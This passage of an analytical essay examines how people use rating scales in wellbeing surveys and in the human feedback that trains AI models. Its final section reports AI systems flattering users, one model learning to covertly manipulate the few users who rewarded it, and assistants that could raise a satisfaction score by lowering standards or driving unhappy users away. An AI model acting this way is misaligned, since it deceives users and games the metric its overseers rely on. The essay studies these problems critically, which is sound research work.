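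They also found cases in which people remembered the past as better than they had reported it. Ukrainians rated their lives no lower in 2023, during the Russian invasion, than in 2018, but they looked back on 2018 as about two points better than people had rated it then. In France, 2020 was among the happiest years on record by current answers, yet people interviewed that year looked back on 2019 more favourably than respondents had rated it at the time. A general habit of remembering the past as worse can't explain these answers. Easterlin's theory can, since people who have come to expect less will judge their old circumstances more generously. (The Ukrainian surveys also interviewed different people in the two years, and millions had left the country in between.)

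Individual memories are often inconsistent with earlier reports. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, note that 37% of British respondents who gave the same score two years running also said they felt more or less satisfied than the year before. Some of this can happen without a change of scale or a failure of memory, because a small improvement may not move someone from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale. But in a seminar abstract published by the Marseille economics school AMSE, Prati reports that features of the scale can't explain all such inconsistencies among more than 27,000 people, and that recall is biased.

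Memories of feelings over shorter periods also vary in how well they match earlier reports. *Are retrospective assessments means of people's experiences?* (2022) compared 92 people's summaries of a period with the reports they had given during it. The summary was statistically compatible with the average of those reports for about half of them, so a simple average doesn't describe how everyone summarizes their past feelings.

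The best argument for using memories is that remembered changes track events in people's lives more closely than differences between yearly scores do. In Kaiser and Prati's British data, 15 kinds of event, such as losing a job or buying a house, explained over 5% of the variation in answers to a direct question about change. That was more than ten times the share they explained of the variation in the difference between this year's score and last year's. Remembered changes clearly contain information, but a man who has just been promoted may reason that he must be more satisfied than last year, without remembering how he felt. His answer would then follow events closely for the reason Easterlin gave.

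### Patients who change their standards

Medical researchers met this problem when measuring whether treatment improves patients' quality of life. They call it response shift and usually measure it with the "then-test". A patient rates her quality of life before treatment. Afterwards, she rates it again and also re-rates how it was before treatment. If she answers 6 both times but now gives the earlier period a 4, the researchers conclude that her quality of life improved by two points and that her ratings became two points stricter.

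Prati and Senik cite research in which people with spinal cord injuries changed considerably how they used a quality-of-life scale over the five years after their accidents. In a 1978 study, people paralysed in accidents rated their earlier lives higher than a comparison group rated theirs. They may have become more lenient and given an ordinary past a high score, or the contrast with the present may have made them remember the past more fondly. If they became more lenient, part of their apparent recovery comes from a change in how they used the scale. Prati and Senik also point out that, contrary to the popular account, the 1978 study did not find that accident victims returned fully to normal happiness.

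Some researchers avoid relying on patients' memories by checking whether their satisfaction becomes more or less closely related to particular circumstances. But this method can't distinguish stricter standards from new priorities. Suppose an injured climber comes to care less about physical fitness and more about her friends. She resembles Ana at one survey and Ben at the next, and might rank the same two years in opposite orders at the two surveys. If she did, shifting or stretching her scores couldn't put them on one scale. And if her priorities have sincerely changed, there may be no error to correct.

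### Tests that don't rely on memory

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, tested whether people's scales stretch over time without asking them to recall the past. If the top and bottom of the scale move further apart, the same event should change people's answers by fewer points, just as an object covers fewer marks on a stretched ruler. Harrison used about 650,000 observations from a German survey between 1991 and 2022 to measure how the same people's satisfaction changed after unemployment, separation, a partner's death, a new relationship or moving in with a partner.

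The average effect of these events fell by about 35%. If the events still matter to people as much as they did before, and the bottom of the scale hasn't moved, the recent German average of about 7.4 corresponds to more than 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. German satisfaction would then have improved a lot, even though the reported average stayed flat.

Stretching should shrink every effect by the same proportion, but the effects didn't all shrink. The effect of unemployment roughly halved and that of moving in together also weakened, while the effect of separation showed no clear change. The estimate for a partner's death grew by 17%, although the data are compatible with anything from a 37% fall to a 72% rise. Harrison attributes the mixed results to imprecise estimates and considers rescaling more plausible than a real decline in the effects, but can't rule out that losing a job, for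 example, hurts less than it did in the 1990s. The test also can't detect an upward shift of the whole scale, because that leaves the effects of events unchanged.

*Back to Baseline in Britain* (Clark and Georgellis, 2010) provides evidence of real adaptation. In sixteen waves of British data, life satisfaction returned quickly and completely to its earlier level after marriage, divorce, the birth of a child and widowhood, but not after unemployment. Scores on a twelve-item scale of psychological functioning followed almost the same pattern. If people had changed only what they meant by a life satisfaction score, their answers to the twelve other questions would not necessarily have returned to normal too. This evidence is limited, though, because those questions ask people to compare themselves with how they usually are, and what counts as usual can also change.

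### What the developer can ask

Prati and Senik recommend asking about present satisfaction first and past satisfaction immediately afterwards, with a recall period that matches the gap between surveys. They also suggest asking at least once about satisfaction two weeks earlier, to estimate memory bias. A developer running a randomized test can learn more from these answers than researchers running a national survey can, because users of both versions had the same average satisfaction beforehand, apart from chance.

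Suppose users of assistant A now rate their lives 7.10 on average and, looking back, rate their lives before the test 7.00, while users of assistant B give 7.15 and 6.90. A memory error that is the same in both groups cancels out when they are compared. If B's users have become stricter by 0.10, B's real lead is 0.15 instead of 0.05. But they may also remember their earlier lives as worse because they believe the assistant has helped them, which would produce the same ratings.

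Asking the same calibration questions before and after the test avoids this reliance on memory. But ratings of grey circles wouldn't show whether a respondent's idea of the best possible life had changed, and a lower rating for John could again mean only that the respondent felt less sympathy for him.

The developer could ask users whether their standards have changed. When Prati and Senik asked Americans this, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, and 20% said it was lower. The question gave the example of someone whose ideal income had risen from $200,000 to $250,000, which may have encouraged people to answer "higher". Longer conversations could show what users meant by their numbers. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (2024), Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues used long interviews to examine whether answers are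 comparable over time.

Even with all these answers, the developer would have to assume how the scale moved, and for individuals that assumption can greatly change the result. In German data from the 1980s, the death of a spouse lowered reported satisfaction by 0.60 points. With Prati and Senik's correction, the fall is 0.80 if the scale only shifts and 0.04 if it only stretches. Evidence from outside the scale can help, but it measures something slightly different. If Iris says 6 and would still refuse to return to her old job, the developer knows that she prefers her new life, but not whether she feels better in it.

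## Scale use in the ratings that train AI models

A developer trains its assistant on people's ratings of single replies long before it surveys users about their lives. People use these rating scales differently too, and this affects what the assistant learns.

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models about topics they chose. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

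Kirk and colleagues wanted ratings because they show how strongly someone prefers a reply, and because researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people, but one of their two measures of users' welfare is the average rating a model receives. The developer averages people's ratings of their lives in the same way.

### A slope and an offset for each rater

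Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated how individual PRISM participants use the slider. Raj first trained a reward model on everyone's preferences, which gives each reply a single score. Each person's ratings then follow a straight line:

rating = α × reward model's score + β + error

The slope, α, is how many points a person's rating rises when the reward model's score rises by one, so it corresponds to the stretcher. The offset, β, corresponds to the shifter, although economists use β for the stretcher. Each person's ratings are compared with the reward model's score, just as they are compared with the average rating of each grey circle in the calibration studies.

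A line through a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj pulls each person's slope and offset towards the population average:

final estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance in true offsets between people, and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. For offsets in PRISM, τ² is about 116 (a standard deviation of about 11 points), and V is about 552 divided by the number of ratings. Suppose a woman's ratings average 20 points above the norm. If she has rated six replies, ω is 0.56 and her final offset is 11 points above average. After fifty ratings, ω is 0.91 and her final offset is 18 points. Pulling estimates based on few ratings closer to the average avoids the absurd results that Benjamin and colleagues feared from correcting individuals one at a time.

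Raj tested the method on 1,394 participants by predicting ratings left out of the estimation.

| Formula used to predict ratings | Typical error, in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| A separate line, pulled towards the average | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The improvement is real but modest, since a typical prediction is still off by 23 points. Most of it comes from correcting offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. Correcting offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, because it only requires knowing who gives high ratings. This is good evidence that people have different offsets, but much weaker evidence about slopes, which matter more to the developer because random assignment doesn't cancel them.

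The developer couldn't replace individual estimates with group averages. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted a person's slope or offset. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Demographics predicted only slightly more about how Benjamin and colleagues' respondents used their sliders.

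The method also reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. But it needs about five ratings per person before it beats a single line for everybody, and with around three it does worse. Predictions became less accurate for 28.1% of PRISM participants. When Raj predicted ratings in conversations that the method hadn't used at all, the improvement shrank to 5.88%.

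In another test, on ratings of how coherent replies were, the method more than doubled the error for two of three models with Llama-style designs. This is limited evidence against the method because the dataset doesn't identify individual raters, so Raj treated five qualities of a reply, such as helpfulness and verbosity, as five raters. The two models also gave nearly the same score to every reply, which left little variation for fitting a slope.

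A more serious doubt is whether the slopes measure scale use at all. Raj reports that differences in values account for most of the variation in PRISM slopes. Suppose most participants like cautious replies and Leo likes blunt ones. The reward model's score reflects the majority's taste, so Leo's ratings will barely rise with it, and he'll get a small slope even if he uses the whole slider. This is the same problem as with Ana and Ben. Offsets have a similar weakness, because participants wrote their own messages, and someone who asked easy questions may have received better replies. These problems don't arise with grey circles.

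### Same rankings, different totals

A linear correction with a positive slope keeps a person's scores in order, so it can't change which reply she ranks higher. Raj confirmed this on PRISM, where the reward model picked the reply people preferred 68.34% of the time both with and without individual correction.

Totals across people can change, though. Suppose Kate has a slope of 30 and Leo a slope of 10, and both rate the same two replies:

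| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate's rating | 80 | 65 | +15 |
| Leo's rating | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Total | 130 | 125 | +5 |
| Kate's lead divided by 30 | | | +0.5 |
| Leo's lead divided by 10 | | | −1.0 |
| Corrected total | | | −0.5 |

Kate still prefers reply 1 and Leo still prefers reply 2, but reply 2 now has the higher total. Raj uses the formula to predict ratings, but a developer who wants to add up different people's ratings has to reverse it, subtracting each person's offset and dividing by the slope. This is right if Kate just spreads her ratings more widely than Leo. If her ratings differ more because she cares more, dividing by 30 removes some of the information the developer wanted.

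The offsets cancel in this example because Kate and Leo rated both replies. The offsets wouldn't fully cancel in a comparison of the 21 models in PRISM, because the average participant rated only 14 of them. A model that happened to get generous raters would have a higher average, although this should even out in a large sample.

### Asking which reply is better

Developers of language models usually ask people which of two replies they prefer instead of having them rate each reply on a scale. Only the order of the two replies matters, so it makes no difference whether a person tends to give high scores, spreads scores widely or treats the steps on a scale as uneven. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that raters also cannot gain by overstating how much they care.

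Ratings also bunch at the top of the scale, which makes the best items hard to tell apart. But a rating takes one click, while a comparison requires keeping two texts in mind. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends collecting both ratings and comparisons. In its simulations, when the order of the best items mattered most, a mixture gave more accurate scores than either kind alone for the same effort.

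Comparisons discard how much each person cares. To get scores from them, developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two replies' scores into a probability:

share preferring reply 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of reply 1 − score of reply 2)))

If 73% of people choose reply 1, the model scores it one unit higher than reply 2. But that 73% could mean that everybody slightly prefers reply 1, with some randomness in their answers, or that 73% love it and 27% hate it. Halpern and colleagues give the extreme case, in which each person makes only one comparison and a population that doesn't care either way produces the same data as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences.

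Comparisons also can't show whether people like any of the replies. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores affect the probability that one reply is preferred to another, so adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well. A developer who targets life satisfaction can't switch from ratings to side-by-side comparisons anyway, because users can't live through the same three months once with each version of the model.

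### How pooled comparisons become a vote

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examined what happens when a developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model to them. The model's input includes the replies but not who judged them, so it gives each reply a single score even when people disagree. They proved that, under ideal conditions, these scores rank replies by Borda count, which is based on how often each reply beats the others.

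This is because, in the best-fitting model, each reply's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. A higher score means a higher predicted share, so the replies that win most often must have the highest scores. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. In our numerical version of their example, 80 out of 100 students lose one point of benefit if a reply mentions the grant, and 20 gain ten.

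| | Students | Change in benefit for each | Total change | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 80 | −1 | −80 | Without the grant |
| Poorer students | 20 | +10 | +200 | With the grant |

Mentioning the grant adds 120 points in total, but the reply without it wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that reply 1.39 units higher. That gap would be the same even if each poorer student gained a thousand points. Accurate ratings would favour mentioning the grant, as long as one point for a poorer student were worth more than 0.4 points for a richer student.

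Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the reward model does rank replies by average benefit if people's differences from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every reply. The grant breaks this condition because it matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

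Giving less weight to extreme preferences can help prevent a small group with very strong views from dominating the assistant. Averages can also neglect minorities. Using American ratings from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated choosing the model with the highest average rating among 100 people. Models chosen by all-white groups tended to do better in the whole population than models chosen by representative samples, but worse among non-white participants.

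### How much benefit a vote can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average benefit a training method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any permitted model could achieve to the average benefit of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average benefit that was possible.

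In their analysis, each reply gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1. Each person chooses between replies by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number that sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. Halpern and colleagues call this number η, and Gölz and colleagues call it β (not the stretcher or Raj's offset). If people choose a reply with benefit 0 over one with benefit 1 in 1% of cases, η is about 4.6.

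Some randomness in people's choices helps the developer because it makes strong preferences count for more. People who care a lot nearly always choose the same way, while those who care little choose almost at random. But adding numbers to a construction from a proof by Gölz and colleagues shows that this compensates only partly.

Suppose 187 of 1,000 users get a benefit of 1 from one special reply and nothing from any other. The remaining 813 get nothing from the special reply and 0.1 from each of the others. With η at 4.6, the first group chooses the special reply 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 39% of the time, so the special reply wins half of its comparisons. The other replies also tie with each other. The special reply gives an average benefit of 0.187 and the others give 0.081, but the results don't distinguish them. With many replies to choose from, the developer will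 almost certainly pick one of the others, which gives users less than half as much benefit.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

At η = 4.6 this is about 2.34. They compare three methods with this limit. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in their analysis it performs exactly like RLHF. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose replies win at least half of their comparisons against any other permitted model's replies.

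| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η when η is large; at most 5.5 when η is 4.6 | Can grow exponentially with η, or have no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | 2.34 when η is 4.6, the best possible guarantee | The same |

The right-hand column is closer to practice, because developers normally limit how much training can change a model. RLHF can do badly under such a limit because the reward model best fits the replies that people compared most often. If the limit prevents the model from giving those replies often, training will favor some rarely compared replies over others based on scores that may be badly wrong.

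These figures are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real training comes to them. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the comparisons come from the model that training starts with, which is a natural way to collect them.

The bounds also assume that a unit of benefit means the same for everyone and that everyone has the same η. If Kate reads carefully and Leo hurries, her choices will be more consistent than his, and the analysis will treat her as caring more. Comparisons remove differences in how people use a scale, but a developer who wants to measure the loss in average benefit must again assume a common unit.

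Developers could instead ask people how strongly they prefer one reply to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes a dataset in which five people put a money value on the difference between two replies, for over 25,000 combinations of a prompt and two replies. It argues that money gives people a familiar scale, but acknowledges that combining several people's amounts may normalize them improperly. For example, the students who most need to hear about the Pell Grant can afford to pay the least, so their amounts may understate how much a reply that mentions it matters to them. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough, under certain assumptions, to work out the mix of preferences in a population, but developers would still need a common unit to add those preferences up.

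### Whether raters agree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether people have stable preferences about replies. They searched PRISM for nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The median participant's ratings differed that much in more than half of their pairs, so the people who contributed many pairs must have been more consistent than the rest.

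One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The example comes from 44 identical repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because their ratings differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such swings are.

PluriHarms gives a clearer estimate of how much rewording a request changes its harm ratings. It includes three pairs of requests that mean the same thing. People's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

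This inconsistency appears to go in one direction, so it may not average out over many people as random inconsistency largely would. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Scale use could explain part of this. Someone who rates every dangerous request near 100 can't differ much from her own earlier ratings, while someone who spreads ratings widely will exceed a 15-point limit more easily. A developer who removed inconsistent raters might therefore favour people who use the scale in a particular way. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

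Inconsistency also matters for comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry model treats inconsistent choices as a sign that people care little about the difference. That seems right for a choice between two greetings. But a person whose answer about a reactor depends on the wording may care a great deal about nuclear accidents, and the reward model would learn that the difference hardly matters to them.

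## What happens to the reports when an AI is trained to raise them

Training an assistant to raise reported wellbeing also rewards flattery, lower standards and the departure of unhappy users whenever these raise the score. Uneven scales and inconsistent raters, by contrast, would distort a survey even if the AI had no influence on people's answers. Most of the evidence so far concerns people's approval of single replies rather than their satisfaction with life, because companies already train on that approval.

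### Pleasing people at the moment of asking

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in most of OpenAI's standard tests. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

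OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from this episode how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The episode is better evidence about testing, because a comparison much like the developer's favoured a version that the company soon decided was bad for its users. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

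In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then tested the effects of flattery in three experiments, in which 2,405 people received either affirming or disapproving responses about a conflict. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got the affirming model became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends, by about half a point. Yet across the experiments, people rated affirming responses 9% to 15% higher in quality.

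The alternative in these experiments was open disapproval, so part of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues also measured approval and intentions, not life satisfaction or whether people later made up. But the result shows a problem for any target based on users' own reports, because the person waiting for an apology may not be in the survey. If she uses version A and her partner's flattering assistant is version B, the harm lowers her score, which reduces A's average and increases B's lead.

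Flattery loses some of its advantage when people are asked later. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion and talked about themselves. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with one version every weekday and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging.

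Conversations with the relationship-seeking versions also left people in a slightly better mood, but after a month Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, plausible effects ranged from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. On a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of two points, those limits would be 0.1 points in either direction, twice the gap between the developer's versions. So even this large trial can't rule out effects of the size the developer is selecting for. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, so a developer who used continued use to check the ratings would be misled too.

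*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 British participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored slightly lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A developer using these scores to choose between the two kinds of conversation would therefore have favored hobbies only if it surveyed people immediately. Everyone in the trial talked with an AI, so it doesn't show how either group would have fared without one.

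Life satisfaction answers can depend on the moment too, because people answering the standard question give the present more weight than their whole lives. If a tenth of the developer's respondents get the survey right after a conversation, and version B's flattery raises their answers by half a point, the overall mean rises by 0.05, which is B's entire lead. Sending the survey at times unrelated to conversations would remove most of this advantage.

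An average can also hide the manipulation of a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. In the developer's survey, an assistant that raised the answers of 2% of users by 2.5 points would raise the mean by 0.05 points. The experiment shows that training on feedback can produce such manipulation without most users noticing, but not how often this happens with real people.

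### Changing what an answer means

Version B would also lead by 0.05 if it caused users to rate the same life 0.05 points higher. Random assignment wouldn't remove this difference. The change needed is small, about a sixteenth of the standard deviation of the shifters that Benjamin and colleagues measured, and people's shifters move within weeks even without an AI.

An assistant could lower a user's standards by repeatedly comparing her life with worse ones. She might then give her wellbeing a higher score even though she feels no different. But the comparisons might also make her feel more content, in which case part of the increase would be real.

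The closest evidence points to standards moving the other way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one, Americans used a flattering AI for three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Those interactions may have become worse, or friends who sometimes disagree may have compared badly with an AI that rarely did. The satisfaction ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

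An assistant may also change how people interpret a question. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions moved people's view of the AI about 14 points out of 100 from "tool" towards "friend", although most people still placed it nearer to "tool". If a developer asks about satisfaction with friendships, some users of a warm assistant may include the assistant in their answer while users of a reserved one think only of people, so the two groups would be answering different questions.

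The developer could ask both groups calibration questions to check whether their standards had changed. But the developer would have to detect a shift of only 0.05 points, which would take roughly as many people as the main survey unless each person answered several such questions.

### Losing the people who would give low scores

The mean can rise even if no user's answer changes. Suppose the developer gives each version to 1,000 people. Version B doesn't improve anyone's satisfaction, but it annoys the least satisfied users, and half of them leave before the survey.

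| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who would answer 3 | 100 | 50 |
| Users who would answer 7 | 500 | 500 |
| Users who would answer 8 | 400 | 400 |
| Users left to survey | 1,000 | 950 |
| Mean answer | 7.00 | 7.21 |

B gains 0.21 points by driving 50 people away, but a lead as small as the developer's requires far fewer departures. If the mean is 7.10 and the people who leave would have answered 3, losing 12 of every 1,000 users raises the mean to 7.15. The result is the same if those 12 keep using the assistant but don't answer the survey.

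The developer should therefore compare everyone it assigned to each version, including people who quit. This requires answers from the people who quit, which are hard to get even with payment. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. In the fourteen-day group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. Pay may explain the difference, since people earned an $80 bonus for the full fourteen days and $5.71 for a single day.

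A drop-out gap of this size could in principle create a false result. If the fourteen-day group had lost people at the same rate as the other group, about one in seven of its finishers would have dropped out. If those extra finishers were all the least lonely people in the group, and loneliness follows a bell curve, they would lower the group's average loneliness by about 0.25 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues reported an effect of 0.10. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, and they got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to allow for drop-out, but reweighting only corrects for characteristics they measured.

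Unhappy users sometimes keep using an AI service. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. They reached 439 of them again about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using it. People who had chatted more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed, and sustained heavy use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, even after a statistical correction for drop-out. The study was observational, so unhappiness may have led people to chat more.

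On a service like this, surveying only current users could penalize a version that helps people. Suppose a lonely user joins with a life satisfaction of 4. The assistant encourages her to make friends, and she does, reaches 8 and no longer needs the service. When she leaves, the survey loses her 8 and the mean falls. A version that raised her only to 7.5 and kept her chatting would score better.

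### Giving extreme answers on purpose

Users may also change their answers deliberately once they know what the answers are for. Suppose three users of a shared assistant each rate two options for its tone from 0 to 100, and the developer picks the option with the higher total.

| | Mia (warm, brisk) | Noah (warm, brisk) | Olga (warm, brisk) | Total for warm | Total for brisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
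| Everyone answers honestly | 90, 30 | 50, 65 | 45, 65 | 185 | 160 |
| Only Noah exaggerates | 90, 30 | 0, 100 | 45, 65 | 135 | 195 |
| Everyone exaggerates | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 100 | 200 |

With honest answers, the warm tone wins because Mia cares about it much more than the other two care about the brisk one. Noah can reverse the result by rating the brisk tone 100 and the warm tone 0. Mia's best response is to exaggerate too. Once everyone exaggerates, the ratings show only which tone each person prefers, so the result is the same as a majority vote, which the brisk tone wins.

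In the developer's large survey, a single user has little reason to misreport. With 25,000 answers per version, changing a 7 to a 10 moves the mean by about 0.0001. About 420 users of version B would each have to raise their answer by three points to produce a lead of 0.05, which an organized group of enthusiasts could do. Users have more reason to misreport when an answer affects their own service. If the developer gives extra help to people who report low scores, a satisfied user who wants the help has an incentive to answer 0.

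Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a training method is strategyproof only if each person's report in effect picks her favourite outcome from a menu that depends on other people's reports but not on her own. Adding up slider ratings breaks this rule, because Noah's extreme answers get him an outcome that his honest answers would not have.

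One solution is to record only which option each person prefers in each decision and then take a vote, which Noah can't exaggerate. Another is to pick a person at random and follow her preferences, which economists call random dictatorship. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer matters only if she is picked, and then she gets what she asked for. In the example, the warm tone would be chosen one time in three.

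Raters can also mislabel comparisons on purpose. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a method by Kleine Buening and co-authors that addresses this by estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median of the estimates. A rater whose estimate is already above the median can't raise the median by making their estimate more extreme. The method is only approximately strategyproof because it relies on a limited number of noisy labels.

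The vote has the usual drawback of ignoring how much Mia cares. These methods also require people to say which option they prefer, and users who have used only one version of an assistant can't do that.

### Using reports to evaluate a system

Surveys can reveal effects of AI that approval ratings miss. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, but giving up AI assistants for two weeks still reduced their loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, and they met more people in person. Some said they had asked family, friends or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as recipes. If a user had rated a recipe from an AI instead, the developer couldn't have learned from the rating that the AI had replaced a conversation with someone she knew.

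The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 standard deviations among the people who answered again. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing. They had chosen a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of that size would be 0.6 points on the developer's life satisfaction scale, twelve times B's lead, so their result is only weak evidence that wellbeing didn't change.

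Participants also knew what they had given up, which may have affected their answers. At the follow-up, the fourteen-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use didn't differ significantly. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, and that people who volunteer for such studies may not be typical.

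Other studies have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an app called Flourish during a university semester. Users' positive feelings improved relative to the control group, and their loneliness fell faster, but the app had no effect on negative feelings. This makes the result more believable, because people who were trying to please the researchers would probably have reported fewer negative feelings too. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who discussed topics with a chatbot for five minutes at a time reported more happiness than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. They gave their ratings right after each session, so the study measured only the immediate effect.

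*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) comes closest to the developer's measure. Users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, reported higher life satisfaction after four weeks. But the study comes from Ash's makers and had no control group. Many users were distressed when they started, and people who seek help at a bad time often improve anyway.

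Luettgau and colleagues' trial shows how a delayed report can help a developer choose between designs. Participants who got advice from a model with access to their personal details reported slightly higher wellbeing two to three weeks later than those whose model lacked this information. Nobody had trained either model to raise reported wellbeing, so the researchers had no particular reason to suspect that one had learned to influence the answers.

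That changes when the developer selects versions by their scores. Suppose each new version changes the mean report partly through real benefit and partly through flattery, and that the two are unrelated and follow bell curves centred on zero. A version that the developer built for other reasons will on average have no advantage from flattery. But if the developer tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, the real share of its apparent gain is on average:

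real share = variance of real benefit / (variance of real benefit + variance of flattery)

If versions of the AI vary equally in benefit and flattery, half of the winning version's gain in reported wellbeing is real. If the standard deviation of flattery is twice that of benefit, only a fifth is real. When flattery does harm, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest it can, the real share is even lower.

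Chance also inflates the best score. If the developer tested 100 equally good versions with 25,000 answers each, the best score would typically be about 0.03 points above the average. The developer can correct this by surveying new users of the winning version. A second survey wouldn't reveal flattery, though, because flattery would please the new users too.

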